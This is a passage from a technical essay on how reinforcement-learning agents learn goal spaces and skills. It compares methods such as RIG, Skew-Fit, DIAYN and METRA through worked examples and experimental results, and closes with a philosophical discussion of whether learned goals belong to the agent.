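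For $L = 10$, the ideal path through the latent space is a polygon with 20 sides, each of length $10 \sin(\pi/20) \approx 1.56$. The reward is highest when a step changes the code by exactly this much, and falls if the step is longer or shorter. Moving faster than the chosen rhythm therefore lowers the robot's reward, whereas under METRA it would raise it.

With the PSD objective, standard simulated robots, including the ant and the half-cheetah, learned repeating movements with a range of periods. The designers wanted this result because walking and running are periodic. Combining PSD with METRA produced more varied skills than either did alone, so a robot can learn both where to go and how to move.

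A designer can also add a task to the objective. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined a DIAYN-style reward with a reward for winning simple games, and they attribute the choice of skills mainly to the games. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent called Wayfarer learns its skills while pursuing the task, so the task influences which ones it acquires.

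### When the objective is not enough

An objective can favour a behaviour that training never finds. METRA's objective would reward a simulated dog for walking away, just as it rewards the ant, but the dog's state has 226 dimensions and its actions have 38. Park, Oh and colleagues tested controllers on the dog in 2026. Those using METRA's or CSF's skills reached their goals 1% of the time, compared with 55% for the team's own method, GenDa.

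GenDa keeps METRA's reward and its constraint on adjacent states. Among other changes, it relabels old experience. METRA stores each episode with the skill that produced it, but the meaning of that skill changes as the network $\phi$ learns. If the robot walks north under the skill (0, 1) and the network later represents north as (1, 0), the stored label is wrong, and training on it gives the network conflicting signals. GenDa replaces the label with the direction from the episode's first code to its last, computed with the current network. It also adds a term that keeps these new labels spread out in all directions.

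Another change is to train the policy on an encoding that leaves out what $\phi$ already captures, such as the robot's position on the floor. Otherwise, a skill learned from one starting point may not work from another. When the humanoid received its state as numbers and started at random positions, it reached its goals 4% of the time with METRA's skills and 68% with GenDa's. From the usual starting position, it reached them 52% and 83% of the time. So two methods can reward the same kind of travel and still produce skills that differ widely in how often they reach a goal.

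GenDa did not remove the bias towards large movements. Park, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that maximising temporal distance makes it harder to learn the small, precise movements an arm needs to handle objects.

Other papers differ on how much the designer should put into the objective. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) keeps METRA's temporal distance but adds a symmetry of the environment to the network. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies several objectives to a simulated fruit fly and compares the results with behavioural and neural data from real flies. Of the objectives tested, DIAYN's best accounts for both kinds of data together. Its limited coverage may matter less there because the aim is to explain an animal's behaviour.

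In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) argue that existing objectives require designers to choose which variables to relate, such as skills and final states, which brings back the expertise that unsupervised learning was meant to avoid. Their alternative, Forward CIP, depends only on how the system's state changes over time (its dynamics). Agents trained with it learned to balance and to keep themselves controllable. METRA would give almost no reward to a robot that balanced in one place, so the objective still affects which skills a robot learns, even when designers don't choose the variables.

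## Which goals does a learned space leave out?

An arm that learns its goal space from pictures can practise only the goals in that space. Colas and colleagues argue in their survey that the agent samples only "within the convex hull of previously encountered goals" in the representation space, whether an engineer defines the valid goals, the agent stores its past states or a generative model learns from them. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board.

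### Inside and outside the hull

Limiting goals to the hull still allows some that the arm has never seen. Suppose the arm has seen the puck all over the table except in a strip down the middle. If (0.4, 0) is the code for a puck just left of the strip and (0.6, 0) is the code for one just right of it, then (0.5, 0) lies inside the hull, and the decoder may well turn it into a picture of the puck in the strip. It matters that the hull is in the space of codes, because averaging the two pictures would give two faint pucks. The hull can also contain impossible goals, such as the hand inside the puck.

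The hull doesn't strictly confine RIG either, because RIG draws its goals from a bell curve, which has no edge. If the codes in one dimension were spread evenly from −1 to 1, a bell curve fitted to them would have a standard deviation of about 0.58, and about 8% of its draws would fall outside that range. With four such dimensions, about 29% of goal codes would be out of range in at least one. The real figure is probably lower, since training pulls RIG's codes towards a bell curve.

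So the literal claim fails for RIG, but it holds for Skew-Fit when that method picks goals from its store of past states. The claim also fits hand-written spaces badly, since an arm's first sampled goal can be a far corner of the engineer's rectangle. It is more accurate to say that a learned generator mostly proposes variations on outcomes the agent already knows. For example, moving the puck to the middle of the table is a new goal, but it still concerns the puck's position.

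### Goals of another kind

Suppose the puck starts in the middle of the table, and the goal is to push it to the left edge and bring it back. At the end, the table looks the same as it did at the start. RIG's reward compares one picture at a time with the goal code, so no code can represent this goal. The same applies to "keep the puck moving" or "never touch the wall". Even "put the puck anywhere in the left half" fits poorly, because the reward is always highest at a single code.

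In their survey, Colas and colleagues call goals like "jump twice" time-extended, because judging them requires a sequence of states. An engineer can accommodate some of these goals by adding a feature to the state, such as the change since the start of the attempt, or by giving the reward function a memory. RIG's training can't make either change by itself. Colas and colleagues also mention goals about the agent's own knowledge, such as learning to knit to make a friend a pullover, and goals with constraints, such as walking as fast as possible on limited power.

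Skill discovery has a similar limitation. DIAYN's discriminator predicts the skill from one state at a time. If the state is only a position, it can't distinguish a clockwise lap of the table from an anticlockwise one, because both pass through the same places equally often. Other methods define a skill by its whole path. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that two such skills can end in the same state if they cross different areas on the way. The designer chooses between these definitions before training starts.

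Language is one way for an agent to set goals beyond the outcomes it already knows. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents IMAGINE, an agent that acts in a simple simulated world while a scripted partner describes what it has done. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", IMAGINE infers that "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable, so "grasp green tree" suggests "grow green tree". It produced 136 new sentences, including 56 achievable goals that the partner never described and some impossible ones, such as "grow red lamp". On held-out goals, it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% without imagination. But it could not imagine any goal about flowers, because the partner never used the word, and every goal it imagined recombined words from a small grammar that the designers had written.

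### Policies as points in a triangle

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) show in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that skills that maximise mutual information do not include the best policy for every possible task, at least in worlds with a finite number of states and actions.

In a world with three states, A, B and C, a policy spends some share of its time in each, with earlier steps counting for more because of discounting. The three shares add up to 1, so each policy corresponds to a point in a triangle. A policy that is always in A is at one corner, and one that divides its time equally is in the centre. Some points may be impossible. For example, if the agent starts in A and has to pass through B to reach C, no policy spends all its time in C.

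If two points are possible, so is every point on the line between them. The agent could toss a coin at the start of each episode to choose between the two policies, and a single ordinary policy can produce the same shares without the coin. The possible points therefore form a *polytope*, a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners are called *vertices*.

The average reward of a policy with shares $\rho(s)$ is

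$$\sum_s \rho(s)\, r(s)$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. A policy with shares of 60%, 20% and 20% gets an average reward of 0.7 per step, and one with 20%, 60% and 20% gets 0.5. An even mix of the two gets 0.6. Since a mixture never gets more reward than the better of the two policies in it, at least one of the best policies is always at a vertex. If two vertices tie, every point on the line between them is equally good. Every vertex is also the best choice for some reward.

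A complete set of skills would therefore need one policy for each vertex. There can be as many vertices as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is more than a million for four actions and ten states.

The construction applies only to rewards that depend on the current state. The shares measure how often the agent visits each state but not in what order, so even having a skill at every vertex would not cover a goal like "push the puck left and then bring it back".

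### Which vertices the skills occupy

Mutual information can be written as the average divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average over all skills:

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\left[D_{KL}\big(\rho(s \mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big)\right]$$

Maximising this pushes the skills outwards to vertices, so every skill is optimal for some task. It also gives zero probability to any policy closer to the average than the furthest ones, so the remaining skills are all equally far from it.

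In the simplest case, the agent can go straight to A, B or C and stay there. (Ignore the first step.) The best solution has three equally likely skills, each of which stays in one state. The average distribution is then one third in each state, and every skill's divergence from it is

$$1 \times \ln\frac{1}{1/3} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

so the mutual information is ln 3 as well. It can't be any higher, because three states have an entropy of at most ln 3. The polytope here is the full triangle and the skills occupy all three vertices. Nothing is missing. Whatever each state pays, one of the three skills earns the most.

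Now suppose the agent has less control. At every step it presses one of three buttons, and its chances of landing in each state depend only on that button. The table shows the results for policies that always press the same button, and each policy's divergence from an even mix of buttons 1 and 2.

| Policy | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always button 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 |
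| Always button 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Always button 3 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.15 |

If the agent uses the first two policies half the time each, the mutual information is 0.31. If it uses all three equally often, the mutual information falls to 0.24, because button 3 leads to much the same places as the other two. The solution that maximizes mutual information never uses button 3. But if only C gives reward, always pressing button 3 gets three times as much as either learned skill. Eysenbach and colleagues show a three-state world of this kind, in which the learner finds only two distinct skills and extra codes would only duplicate them.

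Barring exact coincidences, the number of distinct skills can't exceed the number of states. With $n$ states, the average distribution has $n-1$ free numbers, and the distance from it to each skill, which is the same for all skills, is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation, because it has to lie at exactly that distance from the average. So $n$ skills determine all $n$ unknowns, and another skill would satisfy its equation only by coincidence. In the world with ten states and up to a million vertices, the learner finds at most ten skills.

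Having few codes can lower this further. *CIC* (2022) gives the example of an agent with four codes on a grid of 100 squares. The agent maximises mutual information by moving to the four nearest squares, one for each code, and never learns to reach the other 96.

A goal for every state, which is roughly what RIG aims for, would not necessarily fill the gaps. Eysenbach and colleagues tested a finer version of this idea, with a separate reward for taking each action in each state. In their three-state counterexample, none of the policies that are best for these individual rewards is best for a reward given for being in either of two states. Eysenbach and colleagues know of no algorithm that finds a policy for every vertex.

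### A good starting point for learning

The same paper proves a result in favour of these methods. Suppose an agent will have to adapt to an unknown task. It begins with a state distribution $\rho$ and ends up with a new one, $\rho^*$, at a cost of

$$\Big(\max_{\rho^+} \mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]\Big) + D_{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)$$

The part in brackets is the *regret*, the reward that the agent misses compared with the best possible policy. The second part is a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. The agent picks $\rho^*$ to keep the total low, while an adversary picks the reward to make it high. By the theorem, the best starting distribution is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. An agent can produce this distribution by picking one of those skills at random and running it. The worst-case total then equals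 the mutual information.

In the world where the agent can stay in any state, this means starting with equal shares, which gives a worst-case cost of ln 3, or about 1.10. If the agent started with 50% in A and 25% in each of the others, the adversary would reward it for being in B or C, and the worst-case cost would rise to ln 4, or about 1.39.

Leaving out the third skill is a serious problem for an agent that has to choose among finished skills, but the theorem also implies that it is much less serious for one that can go on learning. Always pressing button 3 has a divergence of only 0.15 from the starting distribution, less than either of the skills the agent learned. The learner leaves this policy out because it is close to the average, and that closeness also makes it easy to move to.

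That depends on a very idealized model of learning, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. The agent adapts by changing its state distribution directly, so it can spend more time in C without having to learn which actions lead there. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that each skill can be any policy, whereas DIAYN's skills share one network. It also leaves out DIAYN's bonus for random actions, which tends to pull skills away from the vertices.

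The theorem further requires the learner to choose how often each skill comes up. VIC can do this, but DIAYN fixes a uniform distribution, for the practical reason that a learned one tends to collapse onto a few skills. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give an example of what this can cost. One action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and another always leads to the second state. With two skills, the best plan is to use the unreliable action 40% of the time, for a mutual information of 0.223. A uniform distribution gives 0.216, about 3% less. The loss disappears if the code is a random number between 0 and 1, because the policy can then assign 40% of the range to one action and the rest to the other. (Five discrete codes would also do here, with two for one action and three for the other.)

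Ji and colleagues also consider an agent that does no further learning and picks its best skill once it knows the reward. In a finite world with random rewards that favour no state over another, that skill's average return is at least about half the mutual information. For three skills that each stay in one state, this lower bound is about 0.54 on their reward scale, well below the actual average of about 1.47.

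However, more mutual information doesn't always mean better preparation. Ji and colleagues compare a starting state that has two easily separable skills with one that has three skills that sometimes land in each other's target states. The two skills have higher mutual information, but the three get more reward on average. The guarantee also fails if some states are more likely to matter than others. In a continuous world, mutual information can grow without limit while the skills end up almost in the same place, much like the robot that stands still and leans at slightly different angles. These skills all get nearly the same reward if the reward varies smoothly.

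### Generating goals and generating goal spaces

All these omissions are goals that one particular space doesn't contain. An agent that could keep producing new spaces might eventually cover them, which is why Sigaud and colleagues separate generating goals from generating the spaces they come from. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, however long it has run, it will later produce something that this observer considers new. Open-ended goal generation can be trivial. A program that sets itself the task of counting to ever larger numbers qualifies if the observer considers each larger number new.

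RIG and Skew-Fit generate goals. RIG can draw new codes indefinitely, although someone watching the table would soon see little difference between them. DIAYN has a fixed list of codes, so it has no new goals once their meanings settle. METRA has a continuous range of directions, but they all specify the same kind of goal, which is to travel through the latent space. IMAGINE generates new sentences until it runs out of combinations.

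Retraining the image encoder is the hardest case to classify. Each time RIG retrains it, the distances between scenes change, so strictly speaking the arm gets a new goal space. If a door swings open for the first time, a later encoder may represent its angle, and the arm can then practise goals that the old codes could not represent. But the new code has the same length and still represents a single image, and the reward is still a distance. Once the images stop changing much, the encoder does too. Retraining therefore seems closer to revising one goal space than to generating an open-ended series of them.

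Producing more spaces would not be enough. Sigaud and colleagues warn that a process can generate a trivial variety of goal spaces, just as it can generate trivial goals. A program that added one more number to its code for each picture every day would keep producing new spaces, but they would all describe single pictures of the same table. A stronger candidate would move from the puck's position to its speed, and then to sequences of pushes, without an engineer adding each step, which none of these methods does.

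## What do experience, the designer and chance each contribute to a learned space?

The designer's procedure and the agent's experience don't fully determine the goal space that comes out of training. Training also uses random numbers, to set the networks' starting weights, draw goals or skills and vary the actions. The formula $G = F(E)$ leaves these out, so write instead

$$G = F(E, \xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the *random seed*, the number from which a program generates all its random choices. The natural way to find out what each part contributes is to change it and keep the others the same.

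Experience is the hardest of the three to change by itself, because the agent collects it through its own movements, which depend on the procedure and the seed. Two copies of a program with the same seed, in identical simulated rooms, should collect identical experience. In practice, changing only the experience means changing the room or the recordings the program learns from.

### The same program in a different room

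In the grid worlds that Eysenbach and colleagues analysed, DIAYN favours two skills that split the grid evenly along a short border. On each border square, a skill has to avoid stepping into the other half, which reduces its action entropy by about 0.35, a quarter of the maximum of ln 4.

Suppose a hall is 20 squares long and 10 wide. If one skill takes the left half and the other the right, each has 100 squares, ten of them on the border, and the average loss is 0.035. If they split the hall lengthwise, each has 20 border squares and the loss is 0.069, so the left-right split is better. Suppose a thin wall is then built down the length of the hall, with a doorway one square wide. A split along the wall leaves each skill only one border square, and the loss falls to 0.0035. With the same program, the best two skills are now to stay on one side of the wall or the other.

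In a related experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent that started in a narrow hallway leading to a large room. Its skills overlapped in the hallway, where they had no space to separate, and spread out once they reached the room.

The surroundings also affect goals learned from images, as RIG's failure with randomly coloured pucks showed. Comparisons between tasks often isolate a single cause less well. Skew-Fit, for example, practised with a door in one experiment and a puck in another, but its designers also changed $\alpha$, so experience alone doesn't account for the difference between the two goal spaces.

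### The same room with a different program

The choice of training objective can determine whether a simulated ant travels at all. A designer can also keep the objective and change the skills with a small edit to the discriminator's input. In the hall with the wall, suppose the discriminator receives only the agent's position along the length of the hall. It then can't distinguish one side of the wall from the other, so the wall no longer affects the skills, which have to differ in how far along the hall they stay.

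Eysenbach and colleagues gave the ant's discriminator only the centre of mass, out of a state with 111 dimensions. Skills then earn a reward only if they take the body to different places, not for different leg positions alone. They present this as a way to add supervision when it is available, and call the resulting improvement on the waypoint course unsurprising.

Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, compared several choices of input. They trained 100 skills for the four-legged Unitree A1 robot with a DIAYN-style reward. To measure variety, they ran each skill for 20 seconds in simulation and recorded the robot's velocity, turning rate and tilt. They divided the range of each measurement into 50 bins and calculated the share that the skills visited.

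| What the discriminator receives | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Velocity and turning rate | 42.9% |
| Velocity, turning rate and tilt | 49.6% |
| All of these, plus joint positions and speeds | 22.2% |
| The same full set, divided among three discriminators | 58.7% |

Adding the joint measurements to a single discriminator cut coverage by more than half. Its reward rose fastest, but most of the skills held the robot still in different poses. Dividing the measurements among three discriminators and averaging their rewards reduces the reward for posing. With 100 equally likely skills, a discriminator that assigns the correct skill a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of $\ln(0.9/0.01) \approx 4.5$. If only the joint discriminator can recognise a pose and the other two are no better than chance, the average reward is 1.5.

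The coverage measure somewhat favours this result because it leaves out joint positions, which are what the posing robot varied. Cui and colleagues also don't report how much coverage varied between seeds. Besides the discriminators, six penalties that the designers added to the reward influenced the skills. One penalises vertical speed, so a jumping skill loses reward however easy it is to recognise.

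Some design changes matter less. In the maze tests that Sakib and colleagues published in September 2026, one learning algorithm averaged 48% success over five tasks with exact temporal distances and 51% with learned ones. They also gave each maze cell its own code of random numbers, which identified the goal but contained no information about distances. In the large ant maze, agents with this code succeeded 31.9% of the time, compared with 30.0% for exact distances and 32.2% for learned ones. Agents with plain coordinates succeeded 15.7% of the time, so making goals easy to tell apart did help. Success was 39.6 percentage points higher when the random code described the agent's own position instead of the goal's.

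Despite these results, how an agent learns its goal space may still matter. The agents received their positions as numbers, and the benchmark supplied both the goals and the reward. In RIG, the code helps determine both the goals and the reward, so with random codes a puck a millimetre from its target could receive less reward than one at the far end of the table.

### What the pictures leave open

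More than one code may fit the same pictures and training objective equally well. A code is *disentangled* if each of its numbers represents one feature of the scene, such as the puck's left-to-right position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that pictures alone can't identify such a code.

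Suppose two or more independent features $\mathbf{z}$ generate the pictures. The theorem states that infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ give $f(\mathbf{z})$ the same distribution as $\mathbf{z}$ but mix the features, so that changing any one of them changes every number in $f(\mathbf{z})$. A decoder can undo $f$ and then draw the scene. The mixed code therefore generates the same pictures equally often, so pictures alone provide no evidence for one code over the other.

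For example, let $x$ and $y$ be the puck's coordinates, each following an independent bell curve with mean 0 and width 1. Then

$$u = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x - y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

also follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and width 1. Moving the puck along $x$ changes both $u$ and $v$. To prefer $(x, y)$ to $(u, v)$, the learner needs a built-in preference, or inductive bias. Locatello and colleagues add that the bias also has to suit the data. They don't conclude that disentanglement is impossible in practice, since real scenes may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit.

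The theorem matters less for goals than it might seem, because the change from $(x, y)$ to $(u, v)$ is a rotation by 45 degrees (with one axis flipped), which leaves all distances the same. If the current picture and the goal differ by (0.3, 0.4) in the old code, they differ by about (0.49, −0.07) in the new one. The distance is 0.5 in both, so RIG's reward doesn't change. A bell curve with the same width in every direction doesn't change either, so the program draws the same goals equally often. An agent with the rotated code would therefore have the same goal space with different coordinates.

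Other maps that preserve the distribution do change the goals. Suppose the program rotates each code around the centre by 90 degrees for every unit of distance from the centre. All codes stay as far from the centre as before, and the bell curve keeps its shape. But codes at different distances from the centre turn by different amounts:

| | Original code | Distance to goal | Twisted code | Distance to goal |
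|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Scene A | (2, 0) | 1 | (−2, 0) | 2.24 |
| Scene B | (−1, 0) | 2 | (0, −1) | 2 |

Scene A earns more reward than scene B with the original code but less with the twisted code, so the agent would learn to prefer a different outcome for the same goal. Such a strong twist is probably unlikely because neural networks tend to learn smooth maps, but that tendency comes from the network, not from the pictures.

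Even a rotation can affect RIG when the codes don't spread equally in all directions, because the program fits a separate width to each dimension. Suppose the codes have a width of 1 in one dimension and 0.2 in the other. After a 45-degree rotation, the width is about 0.72 in both dimensions, and the fitted distribution becomes a round cloud. In the direction where the real codes are tightly packed, the sampled goals spread 3.6 times as far, so many of them won't resemble anything the camera has recorded.

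### The same program with a different seed

Locatello and colleagues also measured how much the result varies in practice. They trained six methods, including the β-VAE that RIG uses, on seven sets of pictures. They tried six strengths of regularisation for each method ($\beta$ in a β-VAE) and repeated every combination with 50 seeds, which produced 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture and a code of ten numbers, and the researchers scored how disentangled each model's code was. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) is a longer version that extends the study to more than 14,000 models and eight sets of pictures.

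In the 2019 study, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Measures that don't require labels, such as how accurately the model rebuilds the pictures, didn't reliably identify the good runs. People would therefore need labels, and so human knowledge of the right features, to recognise a disentangled code.

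Good settings also didn't transfer well to other pictures. Locatello and colleagues chose the best setting for one set of pictures and compared it with a randomly chosen model. On the same pictures with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. On different pictures, this fell to 59.3%, not much better than chance. The effect of a designer's choice thus depends on the data, and the designer's share of the result isn't a fixed percentage.

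The 41% doesn't mean that chance decides 41% of a goal space, because disentanglement scores can drop after a rotation that leaves all of RIG's rewards unchanged. In RIG, the seed also influences which pictures the arm collects. The 41% leaves out this effect, because every seed here used the same pictures. Locatello and colleagues mention RIG among the successful applications of these codes, but doubt that disentanglement explains its success.

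Another of their findings could matter for RIG, which uses the mean of the encoder's bell curve as a picture's code. With stronger regularisation, the numbers in codes sampled from these curves became less correlated, but the numbers in the means generally became more correlated. If the same happens in RIG, a higher $\beta$ would make the goal distribution fit the codes worse, because that distribution treats the numbers as independent.

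Eysenbach and colleagues report that changing DIAYN's random seed had no noticeable effect on the skills and little effect on performance in later tasks. They ran DIAYN five times each on mountain car and on balancing a pole on a cart. In every run, training produced skills with a similarly wide range of task rewards.

Each run may still have learned different skills. In a square room with two skills, some seeds could produce a left–right split and others a top–bottom split. Both agents would have equally varied skills, but only one could go to the left half on command. Eysenbach and colleagues relied on such differences in their imitation test, which used recordings from another seed so that none of the agent's own skills had produced them. The seed also determines how the skills are numbered.

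Small differences in implementation may matter more than the seed. *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (Klemsdal, Herland and Murad, 2021) used DIAYN's objective with a somewhat different learning algorithm. In its preliminary tests, many of the half-cheetah's skills were frozen poses, and the discriminator identified six of them with over 90% accuracy. Eysenbach and colleagues' half-cheetah had learned to run and flip.

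### Putting human knowledge back

Klemsdal and colleagues attribute the useless skills to an under-constrained problem. A complex body can do far more distinguishable things than anyone needs, and the objective doesn't favour the useful ones. An engineer could restrict the discriminator's input by hand, as with the ant's centre of mass, but they note that this defeats the purpose of unsupervised learning. They learned the restriction from examples instead. Their program finds a compressed description of the state that separates the states an expert policy visits from those a random one does, and the discriminator receives only that description.

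In one test, the expert had learned to move towards the lower right of an empty square from a hand-written reward. Ten ordinary DIAYN skills spread out in all directions, while ten skills with the learned description spread out mainly along the line that separated the expert's positions from the random ones. The engineers' task therefore still influenced the skills, but less directly.

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much more complex body, a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions. DIAYN and METRA learned nothing recognisable on it, and with METRA the arms, legs and head moved independently. The paper's method, RGSD, starts from 20 recorded human motions, including walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the humanoid moves, RGSD trains an encoder to give all states in one recording nearly the same direction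 in the latent space, and different recordings different directions.

The humanoid then trains with DIAYN's reward, which for this encoder becomes

$$r = C + \kappa\, \mu(s) \cdot z$$

where $C$ and $\kappa$ are constants, $\mu(s)$ is the direction of the current state and $z$ is the direction of the skill. The product $\mu(s) \cdot z$ is 1 if the two directions match, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 if they are at right angles. If $z$ is the direction of a recording, the humanoid learns to imitate it. In other attempts the program draws $z$ at random, so the humanoid also practises movements between the recorded ones.

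The recordings contained only one sidestep, to the right, but the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by various amounts. It also learned to punch in new directions. In a later test, it had to reach targets in a 20-metre arena while moving backwards. When a target was in front, it took a long detour to keep moving backwards. A humanoid trained on the same recordings with CALM, an imitation method, ended up running forwards despite the instruction. Rho and colleagues' humanoid learned skills that people had not shown it, but these were variations of motions that the researchers chose.

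Designers can also specify which features of the world a skill should change. In Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), *Focused Skill Discovery*, the state comes already divided into variables, such as the agent's position and whether it has picked up a particular tool. Each skill has one target variable, with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{target}} - \ell$$

where $r_{\text{target}}$ is the usual skill reward computed from that variable alone, and $\ell$ is a penalty for changing any of the others.

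Colaço Carr and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds with 16 skills. In one of them, four tools lie in four connected rooms. They measured how many different states the agent could reach by running skills one after another. Focusing the skills multiplied this number by 5.3 for VIC, 2.7 for DIAYN and 3 for LSD.

Another world had resources to collect and plants that the agent destroyed by walking over them. With VIC and DIAYN, the penalty for destroying a plant was as high as 10, whereas the reward for being perfectly recognisable among 16 equally likely skills is at most $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$. When the agent later received a reward that depended on collecting resources but not on plants, it still avoided the plants, while agents with ordinary skills did not. But this protection depends on the designers' list of variables, because leaving the plants out would have removed the penalty.

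*COLLIE* (2026) uses judgements of the agent's own behaviour, which a labeller marks as good, neutral or bad during training. Most experiments used 40 labelled clips of 20 steps each. The program multiplies METRA's reward by a weight $w(s)$ between 0 and 2, which depends on how close the current state is to the labelled ones in the latent space. For example, if the nearest bad state is 0.5 away, the nearest neutral one 2 away and the nearest good one 3 away, then

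$$w = \frac{0 \cdot e^{-0.5} + 1 \cdot e^{-2} + 2 \cdot e^{-3}}{e^{-0.5} + e^{-2} + e^{-3}} \approx 0.30$$

and a step that would have earned 1 earns only 0.30. Travelling through places that resemble the bad clips therefore pays little. The method relies on METRA's latent space placing states from nearby moments close together, because such states usually deserve the same label.

The score was the number of safe floor squares the ant visited, minus the number of unsafe ones. When the ant was supposed to go north, METRA scored −1,426 and *COLLIE* scored 1,333. When it had to stay within a certain range, the scores were −1,247 and 362. But when it only had to avoid holes, METRA scored slightly higher, 1,179 to 1,149. A scripted teacher supplied the labels, using the same kind of rule that defined the score, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people's judgements.

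More labels also made the outcome depend less on the seed. On the northward task, the standard deviation across five seeds was 654 with ten labelled clips and 129 with forty, while the average score rose from 801 to 1,333.

### Five goal spaces compared

The table describes the methods in their original form, without demonstrations, labels or other guidance. Chance affects all of them through the order in which an agent happens to discover things, so the last column lists only the effects of chance that are particular to each space.

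| Goal space | What training determines | What the designer fixes | What is left to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | nothing in the space itself, only the policy | the coordinates, their range and the tolerance for success | nothing in the space, only which goals come up when |
| RIG | which scenes have similar codes, and the centre and width of the goal distribution | the camera, network, code length, β and distance formula | the rotation of the code, possible distortions of distance, and the first random pictures |
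| Skew-Fit | the image code, the store of visited states and the estimate of how rare each one is | RIG's fixed choices, plus the preference for rare states and its strength, α | the same as in RIG, plus which rare states turn up early, though in theory this stops affecting how often each goal comes up |
| DIAYN | the discriminator, and so which behaviour each code stands for | the number of codes, their equal probabilities, the discriminator's inputs and the objective | the numbering of the skills, and the choice between equally good sets of skills |
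| METRA | the latent space, and so which kinds of travel earn the most | temporal distance, the number of latent dimensions, the distribution of directions and the inputs | the rotation of the latent space, which is harmless if the skills rotate with it, and which features it keeps when several are equally long in steps |

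## Does learning from experience make a goal the agent's own?

Eysenbach and colleagues' half-cheetah robot learned to flip under one of its skill codes, although nobody told it to. On one long-standing view, the flip is the robot's own goal because it resulted from what happened during the robot's training.

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the usual starting point, which is that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts (what its sensors pick up) and its own learning. Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 papers in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* and found that many writers on the governance of AI agents still rely on this definition.

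RIG does well by this measure because its arm can practise pushing a puck even though no engineer gave it the concept of a puck. But the definition is about knowledge. An agent can learn everything about how to act while someone else decides its goals, as an engineer does when writing a goal space by hand.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung extends the idea to goals, arguing that a highly autonomous system can develop goals its designer did not intentionally give it. The system may start with some built-in knowledge, as cats do, as long as it can still acquire new preferences. Dung sets a low bar for having a goal. The system must aim for some state in many different situations and keep to it when disturbed, so that attributing the goal to it helps predict its behavior. A reliable DIAYN skill could meet that bar, and the designers did not specify any particular skill.

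A goal isn't the agent's own just because nobody intended it. If an electrician connects a thermostat to the garage door by mistake, nobody intended the door to open on warm days, but we wouldn't say that the thermostat had acquired a goal of its own. Anyone who argues that learned goals belong to the agent therefore has to explain what learning adds.

### Dretske on thermostats and rats

In his 1985 paper "Machines and the Mental", the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that machines respond to symbols that have a meaning, but not to the meaning itself. According to Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, Dretske then thought the same of animals. Beckermann replies that even in people, merely having a meaning is not one of a symbol's causal properties. Dretske offered an argument from learning in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, where he counts a trained rat as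 having at least a simple kind of belief.

Dretske needed to show that the meaning of an internal state can help explain behaviour, and is not just a description we add from outside. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984), he observes that a picture of a black horse can cover a hole in a wall. A picture of a white cow would cover it equally well, so the picture's content makes no difference to this job.

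His solution depends on two kinds of cause. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain them with a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The *triggering cause* is the rising temperature, which bends a metal strip and closes a circuit. The *structuring cause* is whatever led to the strip being connected to the garage door rather than the furnace or doorbell, perhaps the friend's desire to cool the house or let the dog out.

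The strip's curvature *indicates* the temperature, meaning that the two reliably go together. In an ordinary thermostat, the engineer connects the strip to the furnace for this reason. Indication therefore helps explain why the furnace comes on, but only through an engineer who understood it. Dretske didn't think an explanation of thought could rely on someone else's thoughts in this way. He compared doing so to making candy out of candy, in an essay quoted at length in the course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi.

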